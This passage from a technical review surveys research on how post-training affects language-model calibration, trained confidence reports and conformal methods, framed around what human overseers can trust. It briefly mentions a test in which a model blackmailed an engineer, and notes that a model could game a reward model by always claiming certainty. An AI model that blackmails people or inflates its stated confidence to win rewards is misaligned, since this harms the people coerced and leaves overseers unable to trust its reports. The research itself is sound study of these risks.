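OpenAI did not describe GPT-4's training in enough detail to show which stage had caused the change. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured calibration at each stage of training in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The researchers tested the model on predicting ordinary text, recalling names in Wikipedia articles and answering MMLU questions. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers generally made calibration worse, and in almost every run more fine-tuning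 made it worse still. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not make calibration significantly worse.

This need not conflict with the theory, even though supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss just as pre-training does. A model with a low log loss on a small training set may not have a low log loss on new text, and Zhu and colleagues trained on their data three times. The details fit this explanation. Alpaca, the dataset that harmed calibration most, consists of instructions that an OpenAI model generated from 175 examples, so many of them resemble one another. A more varied dataset written by volunteers did less harm. On MMLU, the model trained on the volunteers' data was even better calibrated than the original after one pass, but its calibration worsened with further training.

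The finding about reinforcement learning is weaker evidence. The answers were ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people, and the training used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In the supervised runs, switching to LoRA had greatly reduced the damage. So the result may show only that training a small number of weights does little harm, whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning.

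In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) instead blame preference training. If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, training on their choices tends to push the model's own preference well above 70%, which researchers call *preference collapse*. Xiao and colleagues argue that the effect spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. They measured ECEs of 14–20% in four open models after post-training. However, they chose these models for their poor calibration, and passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent, so the range doesn't show how common the problem is.

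Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, and their results also suggested that preference training was responsible. Perhaps no single stage is responsible. The harmful runs all trained the model heavily on a narrow target, either a set of similar instructions or the preferred answer in each pair.

Preference training could also reward confident wording directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using a reward model called ArmoRM and a standard collection of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They added a confidence score between 0 and 10 to the end of each answer, chosen at random from either a high or a low range. When two copies of the same answer differed only in confidence, ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy 97% of the time for good answers and 87% for bad ones. ArmoRM ranked the bad answer above the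 good one in 8% of pairs without confidence scores, and in 59% when the bad answer had high confidence and the good one had low confidence. A second model, trained with DPO, had a much weaker bias, preferring the confident copy about 60% of the time. A language model trained against ArmoRM could therefore get higher scores by always claiming to be sure.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning made stated confidence worse in practice. Leng and colleagues summarise their main experiment that way, but ECE was lower after reinforcement learning in 13 of their 24 comparisons. The confusion arises partly because ECE can improve when a model makes fewer mistakes, even if its confidence is no more useful than before. This happened with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics with written reasoning, where accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every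 level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence, which here would have gone from 98.5% to 99.6%. The model's confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, either before reinforcement learning (AUROC 0.51) or after (0.52).

### Rewarding correct answers

The same thing happens with token probabilities when models are rewarded for correct answers. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared SFT and RLVR on two tasks. For commonsense reasoning, they trained on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and held out another dataset, OpenBookQA. For labelling prompts safe or unsafe, as a guard model does, they trained on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation data and held out XSTest, which is designed to expose exaggerated caution. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B,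 the largest of their three models.

| Test set | ECE at the start | ECE after SFT | ECE after RLVR | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 16.8% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 7.2% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| OpenAI moderation (trained on) | 17.3% | 3.9% | 10.7% | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
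| XSTest (held out) | 15.5% | 6.8% | 13.5% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |

The starting model is labelled "base", but it had almost certainly been post-trained already. Qwen publishes its purely pre-trained version separately, as Qwen3-8B-Base, and the prompts for the reasoning task use the markers that Qwen's post-trained models put around their reasoning. The starting ECE of 16.8% therefore probably comes from earlier post-training, and the experiment cannot show what RLVR does to a calibrated model. It does show that a little supervised training on the right answers repaired most of the existing overconfidence, while RLVR did not. RLVR lowered ECE on all four sets, but again mostly by raising accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the sum of accuracy and ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident, was about 97% before RLVR and 99% after it.

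Yaldiz and colleagues trained their models without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they added it for their smallest model, ECE on CommonsenseQA fell only from 24.4% to 23.1%. The starting model was already overconfident, so staying close to it could not help much. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that RLVR leaves models miscalibrated.

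Rewarding a model for agreeing with mistakes might harm its calibration more than rewarding it for being right, but despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) found no clear effect. The study rewarded Qwen3-8B for accepting wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103 afterwards, compared with 0.097 at the start and 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning on trivia. A difference as large as the one between 0.103 and 0.097 would often arise by chance (p = 0.38).

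It did not rule one out either, since the 95% interval for the trained model's ECE runs from 0.082 to 0.135. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts. The test questions also contained no planted answers, so they could not reveal overconfidence that appears only when a user is mistaken.

### Before, during and after the reasoning

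The SFT and RLVR models differed in how they answered as well as in their training objective. The SFT models learned to answer at once, while the RLVR models could reason first, which changes what the probability of the final letter means. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the three starting models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of these answers, depending on the model and the task, the model assigned its final choice a probability above 99%, whether or not that choice was right.

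They attribute this to the model having reached an answer before it writes the letter. If its reasoning ends by favouring B, the next letter will be B, and a probability of 99% means only that the reasoning clearly favours B. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched to that choice in 92–100% of cases and again gave it a probability close to 100%.

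They conclude that RLVR cannot restore calibration by itself, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, and almost none of those have moderate confidence. A reward for correctness alone would also give the model no reason to prefer such answers. For an overseer, confidence at the last token of a reasoned answer is therefore a poor measure of the model's doubt.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. One was trained with SFT on a larger model's solutions, one with RLVR, and one with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each token. They measured confidence by how concentrated each model's probabilities were on a few tokens, first at the start of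 an answer and then averaged over a whole solution.

They used the first measure to predict which problems the model would solve. They used the second to choose an answer from many finished solutions to the same problem, by taking a vote among the most confident 10%. The table shows averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Training | AUROC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy when all solutions vote | Accuracy when the most confident 10% vote |
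|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RLVR model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail than about those it solved. An overseer who sent the model's least confident cases to a person would have done worse than by picking cases at random. With enough problems with known answers, the overseer could discover this and reverse the ranking, but would otherwise have no reason to. After reasoning, the RLVR model was the only one whose confidence clearly improved the vote.

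How well confidence distinguished right solutions from wrong ones also changed during the reasoning. The RLVR model's confidence became informative only once it had committed to an approach. The distilled model's confidence was useful early on, but later it could be higher in wrong solutions than in right ones. The SFT model's confidence was the most useful for stopping bad solutions early. On one competition, stopping its least confident attempts cut the text generated to 30% of the usual amount and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%.

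These results cover only mathematics, and two of the four test sets have 30 problems each. They don't contradict the finding about final letters, because an average over a whole solution includes the places where the model was still choosing between approaches. But picking the best of many solutions to one problem is a different task from deciding which problems need a person, and the RLVR model's early confidence failed at the second task.

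### Overconfident but still informative

Much of this evidence agrees once we separate calibration from ranking. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024 on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two wordings of the prompt. The models were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But among the ten most accurate models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. This ability improved with accuracy, with an average AUROC of 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the weakest model, and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest.

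When Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain below a confidence threshold, the models' scores improved substantially, whether a wrong answer lost them one point or two.

They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their evidence for the distortion comes from comparing their chat models with the base models of Kadavath and colleagues, since they did not test base versions of their own. They therefore show that useful information remains after post-training, but not how much there was before. An AUROC of 0.86 might be as good as the base model's or noticeably worse.

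Yaldiz and colleagues measured ranking before and after training, though from a starting point that was already post-trained. Their results for labelling prompts safe or unsafe are less reassuring:

| Model | Moderation data: start | SFT | RLVR | XSTest: start | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
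| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

RLVR nearly destroyed the ranking in the smallest model. In the middle one, it raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.79 on the kind of prompt used in training, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.56, close to chance, on XSTest. An overseer who checked only familiar prompts would have concluded that the confidence had become more useful. Adjusting the temperature cannot reverse the drop on XSTest, because with two options it never changes which answers have higher confidence. The largest model showed no such loss. Chance may explain part of the pattern, since it comes from three models and one held-out set, but the pattern is some of the most direct evidence here about what post-training does to confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

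In larger models and on ordinary questions, post-training seems mostly to rescale token probabilities, and anyone with some labelled questions can correct for that. Post-training can also disrupt the ranking of those probabilities. The losses of ranking described above appeared in small models, on held-out prompts and before reasoning.

### Do repairs carry over to new questions?

Repairing calibration after training requires questions with known answers, and researchers usually test the repair on more questions of the same kind. Sahoo used *matrix scaling*, which adjusts the probabilities of all four options together and can change which option is most probable. Sahoo fitted it on 200 MMLU questions and tested it on 800 others from the same five subjects. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 in the model trained to agree with mistakes, and from 0.101 to 0.060 in the starting model. The model trained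 to agree with mistakes ended up better calibrated than the starting model, which is another reason to doubt that the reward had done lasting damage.

To repair calibration, Xiao and colleagues trained each of their four models on 3,000 exam questions, using log loss on the letter of the right answer, and compared this with temperature scaling. They tested both methods on new questions of the same kind and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions. The figures are expected calibration errors (ECEs).

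| Model | Exam questions: unrepaired | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: unrepaired | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning carried over well. Temperature scaling carried over in two models but did little for OLMo, so Kadavath and colleagues' finding that a single temperature worked across three tests does not hold for every model. The models' chat answers were about as good after fine-tuning as before, based on comparisons by other models.

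However, the shift was to easier questions. All four models were 4 to 16 percentage points more accurate on ARC-Challenge than on the exam questions, and an overconfident model looks better calibrated when the questions get easier. An overseer has more reason to worry about questions on which accuracy drops. The format also stayed the same, with a short list of options and exactly one right answer, as it did in OpenBookQA and XSTest. None of these studies moves a model from chat to tool use, changes the policy it should follow, or gives it a case like the vase, where the training data do not settle what is right.

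Xiao and colleagues also describe a limit on how accurate a model can become while staying perfectly calibrated, which they call the critical accuracy. Below it, training can restore calibration without reducing accuracy, but a model trained beyond it must have some calibration error. When they trained Tulu on the text of the exam questions as well as the answers, its accuracy on new exam questions rose to 83%, compared with 64% for the simpler fine-tuning. Its ECE was 9.0% instead of 2.4%, even though the training objective included an extra term to reduce it. The accuracy gain did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, where both versions scored 80%.

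The limit applies to the probabilities the model itself produces. A developer could still relabel the confidences afterwards, which would restore calibration on the same kind of question without changing any answers.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested two corrections of that sort on their RLVR models. *Isotonic regression* replaces the old confidence with a new one using any curve that never falls, while *Platt scaling* allows only an S-shaped curve. They fitted both on moderation data and then applied them to XSTest:

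| Model | Moderation data: uncorrected | Isotonic | Platt | XSTest: uncorrected | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.2% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 20.2% | 12.8% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 12.2% | 11.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 4.1% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 1.6% | 9.6% |

Both corrections helped on XSTest, but by very different amounts. Isotonic regression was the better method on the moderation data for all three models but the worse one on XSTest for two of them, so an overseer could not have relied on the moderation results to choose a correction for XSTest.

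## Experiments: trained confidence on unfamiliar questions

Developers can also train a model to say how likely it is to be right. This works well on questions like those in the training and usually helps on others too. But on unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence tends to follow how consistently it answers, so it doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time.

### Early tests

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. They paired each question with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on questions of that type. They then tested the model on two other sets of arithmetic questions. One set had questions with several right answers, which asked, for example, for any prime number below 208. The other had multiplication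 and division questions.

On the questions with several right answers, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16 percentage points, compared with 31 for a constant guess fitted to the training questions and 34 for token probabilities. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the new set, but its confidence rose only about halfway to the new accuracy. On multiplication and division, the gap was 19 points, or 10.6 according to another table in the paper. Both figures are worse than the constant guess's 8.5. Lin and colleagues say calibration generalises reasonably well to both sets, but the multiplication and division result hardly supports this.

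In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, a prediction called P(IK), for the probability that "I know". After training on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the largest models were very well calibrated on new trivia. On three other kinds of question they were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were underconfident, although larger models were better at ranking questions by how likely they were to answer them correctly. Training on more varied questions improved calibration but made the models overconfident instead of underconfident. An overseer who saw only the trivia results could not have told whether the models would be underconfident or overconfident on other questions.

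### Rewarding honest confidence

Later work builds the confidence report into reinforcement learning. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced, the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is a Brier penalty, so the best report for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $q=p$. The expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, while claiming 100% earns 0.40.

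Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting 0% confidence. If log loss replaced the Brier penalty, a model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong one, because log loss has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

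| Training | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | Average ECE on the other six | Average AUROC on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, with a second model trained to judge the answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point. On the other datasets, the model's confidence ranked answers as well as on HotpotQA, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was seven times as large. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from the written discussion of uncertainty before each confidence report. Without that discussion, ECE on the other datasets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26.

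Training on mathematics carried over less well, with an average AUROC of 0.60 on five non-mathematical datasets. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the experiment with the same base model and mathematical training data, and found an AUROC of only 0.54 on six non-mathematical datasets. Their method, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, lowered ECE on these datasets from 0.20 to 0.16 but left the AUROC at 0.54. Despite the better calibration, a person who checked the least confident answers first would find errors hardly faster than by checking at random. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.66 for RLCR and 0.69 for their method.

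Separate confidence estimators did worse. Lee and Lee trained an estimator for each RLVR model to judge that model's answers. The estimator's AUROC fell from 0.72 on mathematics to 0.51 elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.83 to 0.57 for Qwen3-8B. This matters for oversight because an overseer might prefer an outside estimator to a model's own report.

### Estimating before and after the reasoning

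Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask the model for its confidence twice. Before the model reasons, the training target is the share of its sampled attempts at that question that succeed. After it has answered, the target is whether that particular answer is right. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematical problems with numerical answers. These are the 7B model's results, using the confidence it stated after answering:

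| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE after RLVR | ECE after CALIBER | AUROC after CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 63% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 38% | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Trivia differs from mathematics in subject and in the kind of knowledge required, so the TriviaQA result is good evidence that confidence can carry over. On GPQA, calibration carried over, but confidence was weak at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The 30B model did better on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.73.

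The 7B model was much less confident on SimpleQA, where the questions are much harder, but its accuracy fell to 5%. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the model's average confidence must have fallen from at least 75% on mathematics to at most 35% on SimpleQA. The 30B model had an even larger calibration error on SimpleQA, 0.40.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, so that the earlier confidence had to predict whether the particular answer was correct and the later one had to predict the overall success rate. On mathematics, the swapped 7B model was slightly better calibrated than the original (ECE 0.024 versus 0.028). On SimpleQA it was worse (0.53 versus 0.30), as it was on the other two sets. A developer who compared the two versions only on familiar questions would have had no reason to prefer the original, which carried over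 better to unfamiliar ones.

### Training for spread and for agreement

Two other methods from 2026 rely less on correct answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALM, which adjusts a model's token probabilities rather than its stated confidence. CALM trains the model to reproduce example answers while spreading its probabilities as widely as that goal allows. The reasoning is that post-trained models are usually overconfident, so spreading their probabilities more widely should improve their calibration.

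Jin and colleagues trained four post-trained models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions, which differ from Alpaca in both format and subject. CALM lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of all four, for example from 0.18 to 0.11 in a Llama model and from 0.34 to 0.08 in Mistral 7B, though Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Results for Llama and Mistral varied between repeated runs. Temperature scaling lowered ECE in two of the models and raised it in the other two, including Llama, where it rose from 0.18 to 0.25. When the temperature was instead fitted on the same kind of exam question, all four models had an ECE of 0.06 or less.

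In a second test, they trained the models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on another, TriviaQA, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. CALM's average ECE was 0.07, only slightly better than the untouched models' 0.08. A rival method, label smoothing, trains a model to give the right answer slightly less than full probability and spread the rest over the alternatives. Its average ECE was 0.65, and for one model it was 1.0, which is possible only if all the samples for each question agree and all of them are wrong.

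The other method relies on agreement entirely. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, have a model answer each calibration question twice and record only whether the two answers match. From many such pairs, a small predictor learns to estimate, from the model's internal state after a single answer, how likely another attempt would be to agree. Nobody has to supply right answers. They tested whether the predictor carried over between groups of languages, between two sets of mathematical problems and among three sets of factual questions:

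| Change between calibration and use | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of the agreement predictor | ECE of agreement among 100 new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of mathematical problems | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Set of mathematical problems | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Set of factual questions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

These are fairly small shifts. If the predictor carries over poorly to a new setting, an overseer could refit it on unlabelled questions from that setting. But better prediction cannot close the gap between agreement and accuracy shown in the last column. Even with 100 samples for every factual question, the two differed considerably. Zollo and colleagues note that if a model is consistently wrong, their predictor may assign high confidence to the error.

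### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

One might expect training on right answers to avoid this problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, a paper from September, found that it does so only for questions close to the training data. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could compute two quantities exactly. A model's *accuracy* on a question is the probability it gives the right option. Its *consistency* is

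$$1-\frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right.

The researchers took questions from three collections and held out whole topics from each. For the general exam questions, they trained on subjects such as physics, law and psychology and tested on history, philosophy and computer science. For the medical questions, they held out ophthalmology, physiology and skin. For arithmetic, they trained on eight types of problem and tested on easy multiplication, a much smaller change than going from physics to philosophy.

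Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, a trained readout of their internal state had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the held-out topics. An overseer could therefore judge much better after training when the models were likely to be right, though part of the difference may come from using a readout instead of a stated number.

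Whether the models' confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the topic. On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). In arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation (0.99, against 0.84 for consistency). The other models generally followed the same pattern.

To see why the difference matters, suppose a model has learned to predict its accuracy on medical questions and then has to multiply 48,213 by 87. The options are 4,134,231, 4,194,531, 4,194,831 and 4,164,531, and the correct answer is 4,194,531. The table gives three ways the model might divide its probability among them.

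| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right answer, 1% on each other option | 97% | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 25% | 0 |
| 97% on 4,194,831, 1% on each other option | 1% | 0.88 |

If a model's confidence matches how consistently it answers, its confidence will be low in the second case, where it is guessing, and an overseer can flag the answer. In the third case its confidence will be as high as in the first, although its answer will almost certainly be wrong. Asking again would not help, because the model would nearly always choose the same wrong option. The shop whose refund period has changed would have the same problem if its model gave the old period every time.

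Qwen3.5-9B made many such errors on the held-out medical topics. It gave the right option a probability close to zero on many questions, yet it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is what random guessing would achieve with four options.

When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and general exam questions. Yax and colleagues also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from the most similar training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The farther away a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

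On the medical and general exam questions, the model's confidence first followed its consistency on both the training and held-out topics. With more training, confidence came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model can read its own consistency on any question but has to learn its accuracy topic by topic, much as an outside observer would. If it holds a false belief as firmly as a true one, its internal state may not differ between the two.

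In a further experiment, the researchers moved the readout from the end of the network to halfway through, and confidence still followed consistency. This weakens the explanation that the readout merely picks up consistency from the output probabilities the model is about to produce. However, confidence largely stopped following accuracy in arithmetic, and its correlation with distance fell to 0.07. Whether confidence follows accuracy near the training data and consistency elsewhere therefore depends on where in the network the readout is placed.

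All ten models were small by current standards and ran in a compressed form. Larger models that reason before answering might notice more of their consistent errors, for example by checking a multiplication step by step. But the training here used the right answers and still did not teach models to recognise such errors on distant topics. Adding more questions of the same kind may therefore not solve the problem.

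### Falling back on what training taught

Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that on unfamiliar inputs a model falls back on whatever fine-tuning taught it to say for unfamiliar examples. If the fine-tuning data paired obscure questions with confident answers, the model will answer other obscure questions confidently, and if it paired them with "I don't know", the model will tend to say that instead. If the same holds for trained confidence, then on unfamiliar questions a model would give the confidence level it was trained to give on questions it could not answer.

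Several results above fit this account. GPT-3 had learned mostly low confidences from hard sums, and remained underconfident on easier ones. P(IK) changed from underconfident to overconfident when its training data changed. The 25% floor in the medical experiment also fits, since a model that can only guess averages 25% accuracy on four-option questions.

Another hint comes from RLCR, for which Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for an answer from two-thirds of their HotpotQA questions. This gave the model plenty of practice at reporting low confidence when it lacked information. Training on these questions generalized better than training on mathematics (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.60), though the two scores come from different test sets.

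On held-out topics, the model's confidence still varied closely with its consistency, so the fallback cannot be a single number that it reports for every unfamiliar question. The two accounts are compatible if the model uses consistency to identify unfamiliar questions. It would then fall back on a confidence near chance when its probabilities are spread out, but not when it is consistently wrong, because it would have no sign that the question is unfamiliar.

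None of the newer experiments tests this directly. A researcher could do so by changing only the confidence taught for unfamiliar training examples and checking whether confidence on distant questions also changed. If it did, developers could make a model more cautious by adding training examples beyond what the model knows, but this would not help with questions the model consistently gets wrong.

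### How unfamiliar were the questions?

In these studies, "out-of-distribution" usually means that the questions come from a different dataset from the one used to train the model's confidence. The subjects are not new to the model, and its pre-training text may include some of the test questions. Lin and colleagues pointed out that the content and format of their questions changed little between training and testing, and suggested testing other subjects and formats. The newer studies change the subject, and the move from Alpaca's instructions to exam questions also changes the format. In every test, however, the model gives a short answer that someone can mark right or wrong.

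A new kind of situation may not have such an answer. RLCR requires a value of $y$ for every training case. To supply one for the coffee robot's first encounter with a vase, someone would have to decide whether breaking the vase is acceptable.

Checking for consistency might still help in some such situations. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model did not blackmail the engineer in every run. Repeated runs of one scenario might therefore have produced different actions, and an overseer could have flagged the difference without knowing which action was right. This check would not have flagged a model that chose blackmail every time.

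## Experiments: conformal methods on language models when conditions change

Conformal guarantees hold even if a model's confidence is poor, but they require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Several papers from 2026 tested conformal methods on language models when this requirement isn't met.

### Fitting free text to the method

Free-text questions don't come with a short list of answers to score, as multiple-choice questions do. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach and colleagues (2024) build such a list by sampling answers from the model until a stopping rule is met. The rule is calibrated so that the list contains an acceptable answer at a chosen rate.

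*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead shortens a single answer. The method splits the answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score too low. To set the threshold from 99 calibration answers, one could find the highest-scoring false claim in each answer, sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest, and take the 90th. If that score is 0.7, deleting every claim that scores 0.7 or less leaves a new answer free of false claims at least 90% of the time. An answer with every claim deleted also counts as free of false claims, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that any useful text remains.

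A third approach, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, has the model abstain when its sampled answers agree too little. The threshold for agreement is set on calibration data to limit the rate of wrong answers. Wrong answers that the model repeats across samples pass this check, as they do in the experiments on trained confidence. The threshold accounts for these errors only if they are as common in the calibration data as in use.

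All three methods assume that calibration and test data are exchangeable. If false claims about a new topic receive higher scores than false claims did in calibration, more of them will remain after the deletion, and the output will look no different to a reader.

### Same model, different settings

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained models and the kinds of question fixed and changed only how the models ran. They tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, using 12 combinations of four temperatures from 0.5 to 2 and three levels of numerical precision. They varied precision because companies often store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory.

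The table shows coverage, averaged over the models, when they ran at temperature 0.5 and the lowest precision. The target was 90%.

| Benchmark | Calibrated at the same settings | Average over the other 11 settings | Average of each model's worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic labels) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

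On the fourth benchmark, which tests phone commands, the average loss was only a few points.

Suppose again that a model gives A 60%, B 25%, C 10% and D 5%, and that the calibrated threshold admits every answer with at least 15%. The set is A and B. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives A 83%, B 14%, C 2% and D 1%. The ranking is the same, but B now falls just below the threshold, so the set misses the right answer if that answer is B. Raising the temperature would tend to make the sets needlessly large.

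An update to a model's post-training could plausibly do the same damage. Kadavath and colleagues had to raise the temperature of the RLHF model they tested to 2.5 to correct its overconfidence, which is a larger change than the halving in this example.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either temperature or precision alone can cause the failure. Their averages don't establish this for precision, because nine of the 11 mismatched settings in the table also differ in temperature. Coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 84.2% across all four temperatures in use. Much of the loss therefore comes from running at a low temperature.

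Their simplest remedy is to calibrate at all 12 settings and use the most cautious threshold. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, this raised coverage for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 76% to 89%. The average set grew from 1.7 answers to 2.6, about the same as with correctly matched calibration. Sets become larger than necessary when the model runs at a higher temperature than the one that set the threshold. In the example, a threshold loose enough to keep B at temperature 0.5 would also admit C at temperature 2. A more elaborate remedy, which infers the likely settings from the model's probabilities, gave one Qwen model sets averaging 4.96 of the five options.

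An overseer who controls the model can avoid the problem by recording its settings and recalibrating when they change, but someone who uses the model through another company's interface may not learn of a change.

### Weighting calibration questions by meaning

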